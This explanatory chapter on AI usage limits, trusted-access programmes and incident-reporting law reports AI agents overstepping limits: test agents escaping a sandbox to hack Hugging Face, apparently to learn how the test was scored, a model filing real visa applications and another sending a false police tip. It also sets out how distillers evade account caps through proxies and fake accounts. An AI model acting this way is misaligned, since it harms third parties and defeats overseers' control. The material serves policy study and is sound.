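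## Usage limits and restricted access

Usage limits restrict what an account can do even if nobody has noticed anything wrong, whereas logs help a provider recognise misuse once it has begun. Providers use four kinds of limit, which target different harms.

| Limit | How a provider enforces it | Harm it targets | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume per account | Counts requests and slows or blocks the account above a cap | Harm that needs bulk, such as mass fraud or distillation | More accounts |
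| Who may have an account | Checks location, payment details, age or identity documents | Use by banned people or from countries the provider doesn't serve | False identities, stolen keys, resellers |
| Capabilities | Blocks risky requests or passes them to a weaker model, with exceptions for approved customers | Harm from a few expert answers, such as help with a pathogen | Disguised requests, an approved customer's access, another model |
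| Time spent | Measures sessions, then shows a reminder or ends them | Excessive or compulsive use | Another person's account, another service |

A cap per account achieves little if one person can open a hundred accounts, so volume limits depend on the checks at sign-up.

### The price of getting round a volume limit

Suppose a misuser needs V answers, and each account supplies at most L of them before a cap or a ban stops it. The misuser then needs V/L accounts. If each further account costs k, in money or effort, getting round the limit costs about

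k · V / L

on top of the provider's normal charges. With V = 1 million, L = 1,000 and k = $5, the misuser needs 1,000 accounts, which cost $5,000.

Halving L or doubling k doubles this cost. A lower cap hurts heavy users, while an identity check inconveniences everyone who signs up, though usually only once.

L also depends on how long an account stays open. An account capped at 100 answers a day supplies 3,000 if it lasts thirty days but only 300 if the provider bans it after three. In this example, faster detection means an evader needs ten times as many accounts to get the same number of answers, while nothing changes for honest customers.

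Providers can also raise V by making each answer less useful to a distiller. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mentions real-time defences that can make the copy perform worse.

Even a large number of accounts can be affordable. Anthropic found a China-based studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps. The personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. With L = 1,000 and k = $5, the studio would have needed 2,360 accounts, which would have cost $11,800, or about 47 cents per person contacted. The studio charged users for further messages, so a few paying victims might have covered the cost of many accounts.

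### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with an average of about 670 exchanges per account.

If each account cost $5, the total was $120,000, or less than one cent per exchange. That is unlikely to deter a company that trains leading AI models. To raise the total to $12 million, Anthropic would have to charge $500 per account or cap each one at about seven exchanges. A cap that low would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

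In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The largest, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The published figures for four of the campaigns are enough to estimate how heavily the developer used each account.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
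| Zhipu (Z.ai), ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot AI, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Under a cap of 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts on its peak day instead of 3,500. The same cap would hardly have affected Xiaomi or Moonshot AI, whose average accounts were no busier than an ordinary customer's. Moonshot AI was secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, so the requests probably looked ordinary too.

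Bans did not stop the campaigns either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Many distillers buy access through proxy services, which resell Claude and other leading models. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Such a network spreads the cost of its accounts over many buyers, which lowers k for each of them.

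Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning the accounts one at a time. The same proxy networks sell access to several companies' models, so cooperation between providers, such as the information sharing about distillation that began in April, could help.

In the September report, the campaigns for which Anthropic gives totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in February. The periods differ, and better detection may explain part of the increase. The figures also rest on Anthropic's own attribution, and the company uses them to argue for export controls on AI chips. Still, they are good evidence that the existing limits did not stop well-funded companies, although nobody knows how much more these companies would have taken without the limits.

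### When a few answers are enough

A volume limit has no effect on a misuser whose task needs less usage than one account allows. One customer of a Claude reseller used the model to write a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic says this took about an hour. The reseller's account served more than a dozen customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days, so a cap might have hindered the reseller, but not a single job of this size.

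Capability limits are better suited to such cases, but they are hard to apply to dual-use work. Anthropic's classifier did not block the grant application, and it let through most of the work in two cases involving venoms and toxins. The researchers' stated aims were largely therapeutic, but the same methods could produce poisons. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts in these two cases because their users had evaded its regional restrictions.

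Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. This is reasonable where a user's purpose matters more than the wording of the request. But the work on venoms and toxins was part of state-supported research programmes, so the researchers might well have passed a check that required only a genuine scientific affiliation. Those running a trusted-user programme also have to decide which institutions and governments to trust.

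Some distillation also needs fewer answers than the largest campaigns collected. Google identified more than 100,000 prompts in a campaign to copy Gemini's reasoning in other languages. At 670 prompts per account, sending 100,000 prompts would take only about 150 accounts. Google recognised the attack in real time and says it protected the model's internal reasoning.

A limit also can't raise a misuser's cost above P, the price of the cheapest unrestricted substitute that does the job, so the misuser pays at most the smaller of k·V/L and P. Suppose stricter identity checks raise k·V/L from $5,000 to $50,000, while an open-weight model can do the same work for $8,000. The misuser then pays $8,000, and raising k·V/L beyond that amount burdens only the provider's other customers. P should include the cost of the substitute's poorer results, so a provider with a better model can usefully set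 a stricter limit.

Distillers also have substitutes for direct access. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which doesn't require an account, and MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

### Restricted access to cyber and biology capabilities

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely because of its hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI tried to make its tools more widely available for defence, with stricter verification for more powerful capabilities.

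The two approaches have since become more alike. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that pass some high-risk cyber and biology requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that customers on its Enterprise plans could scan their own code with Mythos 5.

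Approved and ordinary customers may now be using the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while only vetted organisations and researchers can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three access tiers for security work, and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* covers the company's specialised biology models.

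| Programme | Who may apply | Main checks | What it still withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification, and a description of the security work | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins) and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of expertise and strict security controls | High-risk tests of critical infrastructure |
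| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Activities banned in every tier, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Identity, intended use and risk | Specialised cyber models, and in most cases relaxed safeguards on the newest general models |
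| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | The same factors, under a separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber, unless OpenAI approves it separately |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Discovery | Businesses and US university labs | Organisation, research and intended use | The Research models |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass an additional review | A separate assessment for more advanced work | Use in products for outside customers |

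The checks can be demanding. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has existed for at least a year, has public information about its services, employs two certified testers and can document recent work.

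Both companies also restrict biology work on their general models. Life scientists can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a research purpose that fits the applicant's institution. Under OpenAI's terms, the institution must have controls against misuse by its own staff and must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects its access has been misused.

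Providers can still limit employees' access after approving their organization. According to OpenAI, an administrator must enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and it must also be turned on for each request. OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may no longer use static keys. These rules make stolen access less useful, but they can't stop a dishonest employee who follows them.

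### When only one provider restricts a capability

Shortly before it released GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to distil the hacking ability of Anthropic's Fable model. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu gave up. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another US developer's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The restriction protected Fable but moved some of the activity to a competitor's model and some to an older Anthropic model, so a provider that restricts its newest model should also check what its older ones allow.

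If a rival offers an equally capable model without the restriction, the stricter provider is in the same position as the fictional OrionAI with a lax competitor. It loses to the rival both misusers and legitimate customers who fail the checks or don't want to wait for them. Most of the benefit comes only when the last provider with a comparable model adopts the restriction.

The strictness of the checks also matters, because an impostor can apply wherever approval is easiest. An individual with Anthropic's Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 for tasks such as malware analysis, while one with Daybreak Blue gets relaxed safeguards on several OpenAI models, but not on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone with a convincing false identity might therefore prefer Anthropic's programme, even though its higher tiers require far more evidence.

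Rejected applicants can reapply, and Anthropic allows this after seven days, so reviewers should compare new applications with earlier ones. Providers could also warn one another about forged documents, which would reveal much less about honest applicants than sharing a list of rejections would.

### Identity checks at cloud hosts

Many customers reach a model through a cloud host instead of its developer. Anthropic asks these customers to prove that they administer a particular AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure account, and links its approval to that account. This prevents someone from claiming a well-known company's approval for an unrelated account.

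The checks for ordinary accounts matter more for distillation. The proxy networks described in Anthropic's February report spread their traffic over Anthropic's own service and several cloud platforms, so strict checks on one platform could push them to another. Even within one company, checks are weaker for some types of account. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

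An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. The reseller behind the orthopoxvirus application could have passed the check with one genuine passport and still served a dozen strangers. This is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic limit approved customers' ability to pass on their access. Anthropic does allow a security firm to use the model for its clients if the firm gets separate approval, its staff review the results, and the clients never prompt the model themselves.

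Cloud hosts also rent out the computers on which people run open-weight models and other software. The criminal who searched 1.8 million Android apps for keys used ten rented AWS servers, and the dating app studio ran part of its system on Google Cloud. A host that knows who its customer is can shut down such an operation and help investigators, even when no AI provider sees the prompts. But renting ten servers is ordinary, and someone with a suitable computer at home doesn't need a host. Identity checks by hosts are therefore more promising against misuse that needs a lot of computing power than against small-scale misuse of a downloaded model.

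### Limits on time

Time limits target harm from use itself, such as compulsive gaming or dependence on a chatbot. China has tried the strictest version on a large scale. From November 2019, online game companies had to limit players under 18 to one and a half hours a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m.

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heavy play became less common. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. They used records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The data covered about 2.4 billion player profiles and 7 billion hours of play in China, over the eleven weeks on either side of the rule.

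The share of profiles with heavy play in a given week was 0.77% before the rule and 0.88% afterwards. The odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high after the rule, well below the factor of 2 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest change that would matter in practice. They also found no reduction in a separate analysis that followed 10,000 individual profiles, or after China cut the allowance to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays in September 2021.

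The rise does not show that the rule backfired, because heavy play increased by as much or more in countries such as Belgium and Sweden over the same weeks. The researchers think the most plausible explanation for their results is that the policy was ineffective. Children may have borrowed adults' accounts or moved to games from small companies that did not comply. Unity's data come mainly from small developers, so they might include players who had left the large, compliant games.

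However, the data don't show whether children played less, because they don't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest gaming company, reported in 2020 that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playtime on its games in China. If minors also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in Unity's data, and all of them had stopped, the rate of heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%. Normal weekly variation could easily hide a drop that small. The study is good evidence that the rule did not reduce heavy play across this part of the market, but weak evidence about its effect on children.

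Rules for AI companions, chatbots designed for an ongoing personal relationship, are milder. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires the service to tell users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they are not communicating with a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar reminder every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Neither law requires the service to end the conversation.

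Reminders are easier to introduce than hard limits, but an adult who sees one can keep using the service. California's rule also depends on knowing a user's age, which caused trouble in China. Both rules count time on one service, so a teenager who spends two and a half hours with each of two companions may never see a three-hour reminder. A limit on total time would require the services to recognise the same teenager, and the loss of privacy could outweigh the benefit.

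### The cost to legitimate users

Capability limits may have little effect on most customers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. But an average over many kinds of science doesn't show the effect on the few people whose work resembles misuse. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

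Anthropic warns that even approved customers may find permitted security work blocked. It aims to review Red Team applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews, a delay that attackers using open-weight models don't face. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, which helps firms that do some defensive work but not those that mainly test clients' systems.

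Independent researchers and small firms are particularly disadvantaged. Individuals can't apply for the higher cyber tiers at either company, even though some find serious flaws on their own. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is open only to labs at US universities. Large organisations are more likely to have the certificates, compliance staff and existing contracts that make approval easier.

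Restricted access also gives AI companies considerable influence over the security industry because, as Axios points out, they now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees a violation of its policies. Governments can also intervene. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the government approved. A company that relies on one restricted model for defence should keep an alternative ready.

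Identity checks also take customers' time and put their privacy at risk, since every provider that stores passports becomes a target for thieves. Anthropic can require verification when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, instead of checking every customer. If a check takes ten minutes, verifying a million customers takes them about 167,000 hours, while verifying the most suspicious 1% takes about 1,700. Selective checks will miss misusers who behave like ordinary customers, so they suit general-purpose models better than the few capabilities that can do serious harm in a single conversation.

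## Reporting incidents

Limits and identity checks will sometimes fail. If companies report how their safeguards failed, competitors can repair their own in time and governments can hold the companies responsible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It finds that few systems aim both to share lessons and to hold companies responsible, because people are reluctant to volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine them.

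### The Hugging Face incident

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. Researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online and then, apparently without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models and datasets.

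Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the agents were its own. For five days, the public knew about the attack but not whose models were behind it.

OpenAI later published a report and allowed an outside investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. According to early accounts, the agents had been trying to get the answers to the test. METR concluded in its August report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

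The case is a difficult one for reporting rules. It involved a serious breach, an unreleased model and a victim unconnected to the test, but nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

### What counts as an incident

Wei and Heim's working definition of an incident is an event that caused or could have caused harm. This includes near misses but not mere flaws, such as a jailbreak nobody has used yet.

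Near misses are worth collecting because they are so common. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues, which Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a rule that required reports only of major harm would capture fewer than 10 of every 1,000 incidents. The other incidents could reveal many of the same weaknesses before anyone is badly hurt.

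A low threshold can also produce more reports than the recipient can handle, while a vague one lets companies decide what to leave out. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled cars for the same problem it had disputed. Companies can abuse exceptions too. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and Kesari (2023) found that companies failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

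In October 2026, three US agencies published a definition of a "control incident" that does not depend on harm. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that one occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator had set. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

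In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) applies the definition to a case in which Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, so a rule based on harm would have missed the episode.

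An operator can apply this definition before it knows how much damage an agent has done. But the definition excludes actions that an attacker provokes, for instance through prompt injection, and it is not meant for ordinary misuse. A user who asks a chatbot for fifty fake bank messages has not caused a control incident, so reporting misuse requires a separate category.

### Who reports, and to whom

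The developer usually knows most about its model, but others may see the damage first, as Hugging Face did. In US aviation, air traffic staff submitted 7% of the reports of aircraft hitting wildlife and added information to another 7%. In a European Commission poll, consumers reported product problems to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency only 10%.

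A customer who has trouble with a travel agency's chatbot will therefore probably write to the agency. The model's developer learns of the problem only if the agency passes it on. US pesticide reporting relies on such chains, in which local, state and national systems forward information to one another.

Who receives reports also affects what people will report. Aviation staff can report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the reporters' names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports in enforcement. This system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs a similar system for railroads, but only 23 of 800 US railroad companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they considered it ineffective.

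AI may be more like rail than aviation. Wei and Heim point out that competition discourages AI developers from sharing information, and that the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the aviation programmes. AI incidents also affect many sectors.

Mandatory reporting depends less on goodwill. Device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit an estimated 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. Kesari found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring careless practices. The best arrangement is probably mandatory reporting to a regulator for severe incidents and a separate voluntary channel, run by someone else, for the rest.

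Anyone reporting an incident also needs to know where to send the report. The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point that forwards reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea to the right agencies. But for cyber incidents, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that when an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company told the government by emailing a general public inbox.

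### Deadlines and evidence

The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines lead to unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause. Phased reporting mostly avoids this problem because the company sends a brief notice within days and adds details as it learns them. The EU's code of practice takes this approach. Signatories send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days after that.

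The effect of a reporting deadline also depends on when it starts. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A 72-hour deadline that starts on discovery would have saved a few days at most, because nearly all of the delay came before detection. It would have made more difference in the Medicare case, where OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before telling the Australian government. OpenAI has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

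Investigators need enough evidence to reconstruct what an agent did. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the three US agencies ask operators to preserve model weights and test environments as far as an investigation requires, and recommend tamper-resistant logs. Signatories of the EU code must keep their documentation for at least five years.

If a customer has zero data retention, the provider may have no prompts to preserve after an incident. A reporting rule could require these customers to keep their own logs for a set period and release them after a serious incident. Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes document less on purpose because they fear that a court will see the records.

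### Who investigates, and who learns the result

A company can investigate its own incident fastest, but it has an interest in the outcome. In US aviation, the independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. Companies cooperate with it partly because doing so gives them access to information about the accident. AI has no equivalent body. METR could investigate the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI agreed, and GovAI observes that such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

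Other developers need details to learn from an incident. Arnold and Llerena list some that were missing from OpenAI's first account, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. State laws require incident reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. Some also restrict what state agencies can share from companies' assessments of their internal models, so a federal agency that could act on a warning may never receive it.

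Nuclear power has a better reporting system. Countries generally need a national system before they join the International Atomic Energy Agency's. The national systems filter out local problems and pass on cases with wider lessons. An AI regulator could similarly pass on reports of a flaw in a widely used sandbox, and leave a chatbot's wrong refund to the company that runs the chatbot.

### The rules in December 2026

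Under most of these laws, who must report depends on how much computation was used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation. The entries for California and the EU draw on *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff.

| Rule and status | Who must report | Who is outside | What they must report | Deadline |
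|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOPs | Developers of smaller models, deployers, users | Injury or death after loss of control or theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, certain cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
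| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models, defined by the money and computation needed for training | Much the same groups as in California | Essentially the same events | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, in force | Providers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOPs and deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver | Providers of smaller general-purpose models | "Serious incidents", such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property | Without undue delay |
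| EU code of practice, in force | Signatories of its safety and security chapter | Holdouts such as Meta, which still fall under the Act | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| US federal practices, voluntary | Nobody, but they address organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents | Deployers are not the main audience but can use them | Control incidents and near misses | Public details "as early as feasible" |
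| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Developers of frontier models, with duties that depend on their size | Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties | Serious safety incidents | "Timely", according to its sponsor |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill | Developers of models that the US Department of Commerce designates | Developers of all other models | Attempts to evade oversight or shutdown, theft of weights, dangerous hacking or weapons capabilities, autonomous AI development | 7 days |

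Illinois has passed SB 315, which is close to New York's law and takes effect at the same time. California's fine of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

All the US state laws leave out the travel agency, its cloud host and most developers of small open-weight models. Matias and Zhang argue that computing thresholds are a poor guide to the risks of agents. They prefer criteria such as how autonomously an agent works, where it operates and which tools it can use. A small model with access to a company's bank account can do more damage than a large one that only answers questions.

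The federal process has more political weight than legal force. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when an agent breaks out of its test environment.

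Either bill could change that. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates the AI Incident Reporting Act to 25 June. According to the sponsor's announcement in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

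The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July and would set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would bring the Californian, New York and Illinois laws on frontier safety under federal control. That could lower protection if the federal rule were weaker. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to widen incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. A new Congress begins in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce either bill if it has not passed by then.

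### How the rules handled the Hugging Face incident

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. An earlier analysis by Arnold and Llerena suggests why. Three of the four categories in the state's law require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

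The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if three conditions hold:

- The model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents escaped their sandbox, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide this.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. This condition probably holds, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
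- The incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the damage was so far from a mass disaster.

A company may have to investigate an incident thoroughly to tell whether all three conditions hold, but one purpose of a report is to start such an investigation. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because its law uses essentially the same definition.

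In the EU, OpenAI did notify the authorities, but it is unclear whether it had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the breach. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. OpenAI and the code's other signatories have agreed to report serious breaches within five days.

The notification gave the AI Office something to examine, and the Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened its own investigation. But the notification did not require anyone to commission an independent external investigation, and EU rules do not require developers to routinely share their lessons with the rest of the industry.

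The breach fits the US federal practices' definition of a control incident well, but the agencies published the practices three months too late, and reporting would have been voluntary. The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably have covered the breach too, since its list includes attempts to evade human oversight. However, Commerce would first have had to designate the models, and one of them was still unreleased.

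### Should companies have to report near misses?

GovAI's brief of September 2026 makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
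5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Most of these address a weakness that the Hugging Face incident exposed. With better tracing, for example, Hugging Face might have learned at once whose agents it was dealing with.

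The Frontier Model Forum had argued against the first recommendation in May, four months before GovAI published it. In the Forum's view, mandatory rules that are too broad could discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. It also notes that requiring reports does not give the recipient the staff to act on them.

The disagreement is about how developers would react to a mandate. Suppose they notice 100 near misses a year and voluntarily report 20. Under a mandate, they report 70% of those they notice, but they also monitor less closely and notice only 60. The authorities then receive 42 reports, about twice as many as before. At the same 70% rate, the number of reports would fall below 20 only if developers noticed fewer than 29 near misses.

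A mandate could also make reports less useful, because a paragraph that lawyers have approved teaches other developers less than an engineer's frank account. If each mandatory report were half as useful as a voluntary one, 42 of them would be as useful as 21 voluntary ones, which is barely an improvement. A mandate is therefore much easier to justify if it includes minimum standards for monitoring and protection for candid reports.

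Recent events suggest voluntary disclosure is not enough. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Companies may have shared other near misses privately through the Forum's exchange, but outsiders can't check whether they have.

A sensible compromise would be to require a short notice for every control incident and a summary of near misses every three months. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for less urgent events and suggest laws could let companies combine and anonymise them. Regulators could then ask for details where a pattern looks worrying.

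### Legal protection for those who report

A candid report may record what failed, when the company noticed and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer warns that these details are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

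AI companies have little legal protection when they report incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, reports that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Even if agencies agreed, private parties could still sue. A well-designed safe harbour would protect the report but not the conduct it describes, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility for serious negligence by reporting it promptly.

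Under SB 53, California-based staff who assess or manage risks may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, and their employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. All California-based employees have protection when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law by their employer, such as misleading the public about catastrophic risks.

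In the EU, signatories of the code promise not to retaliate against staff who report risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, employees with contracts under EU law also have enforceable protection, and the AI Office has an online tool for their reports. These protections matter most when a company decides not to report an incident, because an employee may then be the only person who can report it.

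### Voluntary channels and providers that stay outside

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposal for confidential reporting across the industry. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft on 4 August and named Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among its authors. All five belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. None of the five develops a leading closed model.

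Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out the draft's terms. Members would report unauthorised access to other parties' systems, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses. They would have to report even if the agent believed that it was in a simulation. They would preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it had. The timetable has four steps:

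1. Notify affected organisations as soon as possible.
2. Send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. Publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate.
4. Provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

An NVIDIA executive told Axios that the plan follows NASA's aviation system, but SAFE has no formal safe harbour. That is a serious omission, because Wei and Heim credit the success of NASA's system partly to legal protection. SAFE also does not appear to have moved beyond the draft stage since August.

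If SAFE does start, it will have no power over a holdout. Its members could still report attacks on their systems by a holdout's agents, and SAFE could publish tests and detection rules that anyone can use. A holdout could use these without contributing, but that would do the members little harm. The bigger problem is that failures specific to the holdout's models may never become known.

FLARE-AI lets anyone report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system, and it can record the problem without the provider's cooperation. It aims to send a single report to every organisation affected. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) point out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher warning a dozen organisations about the same jailbreak could otherwise spend a day or more filling in their forms.

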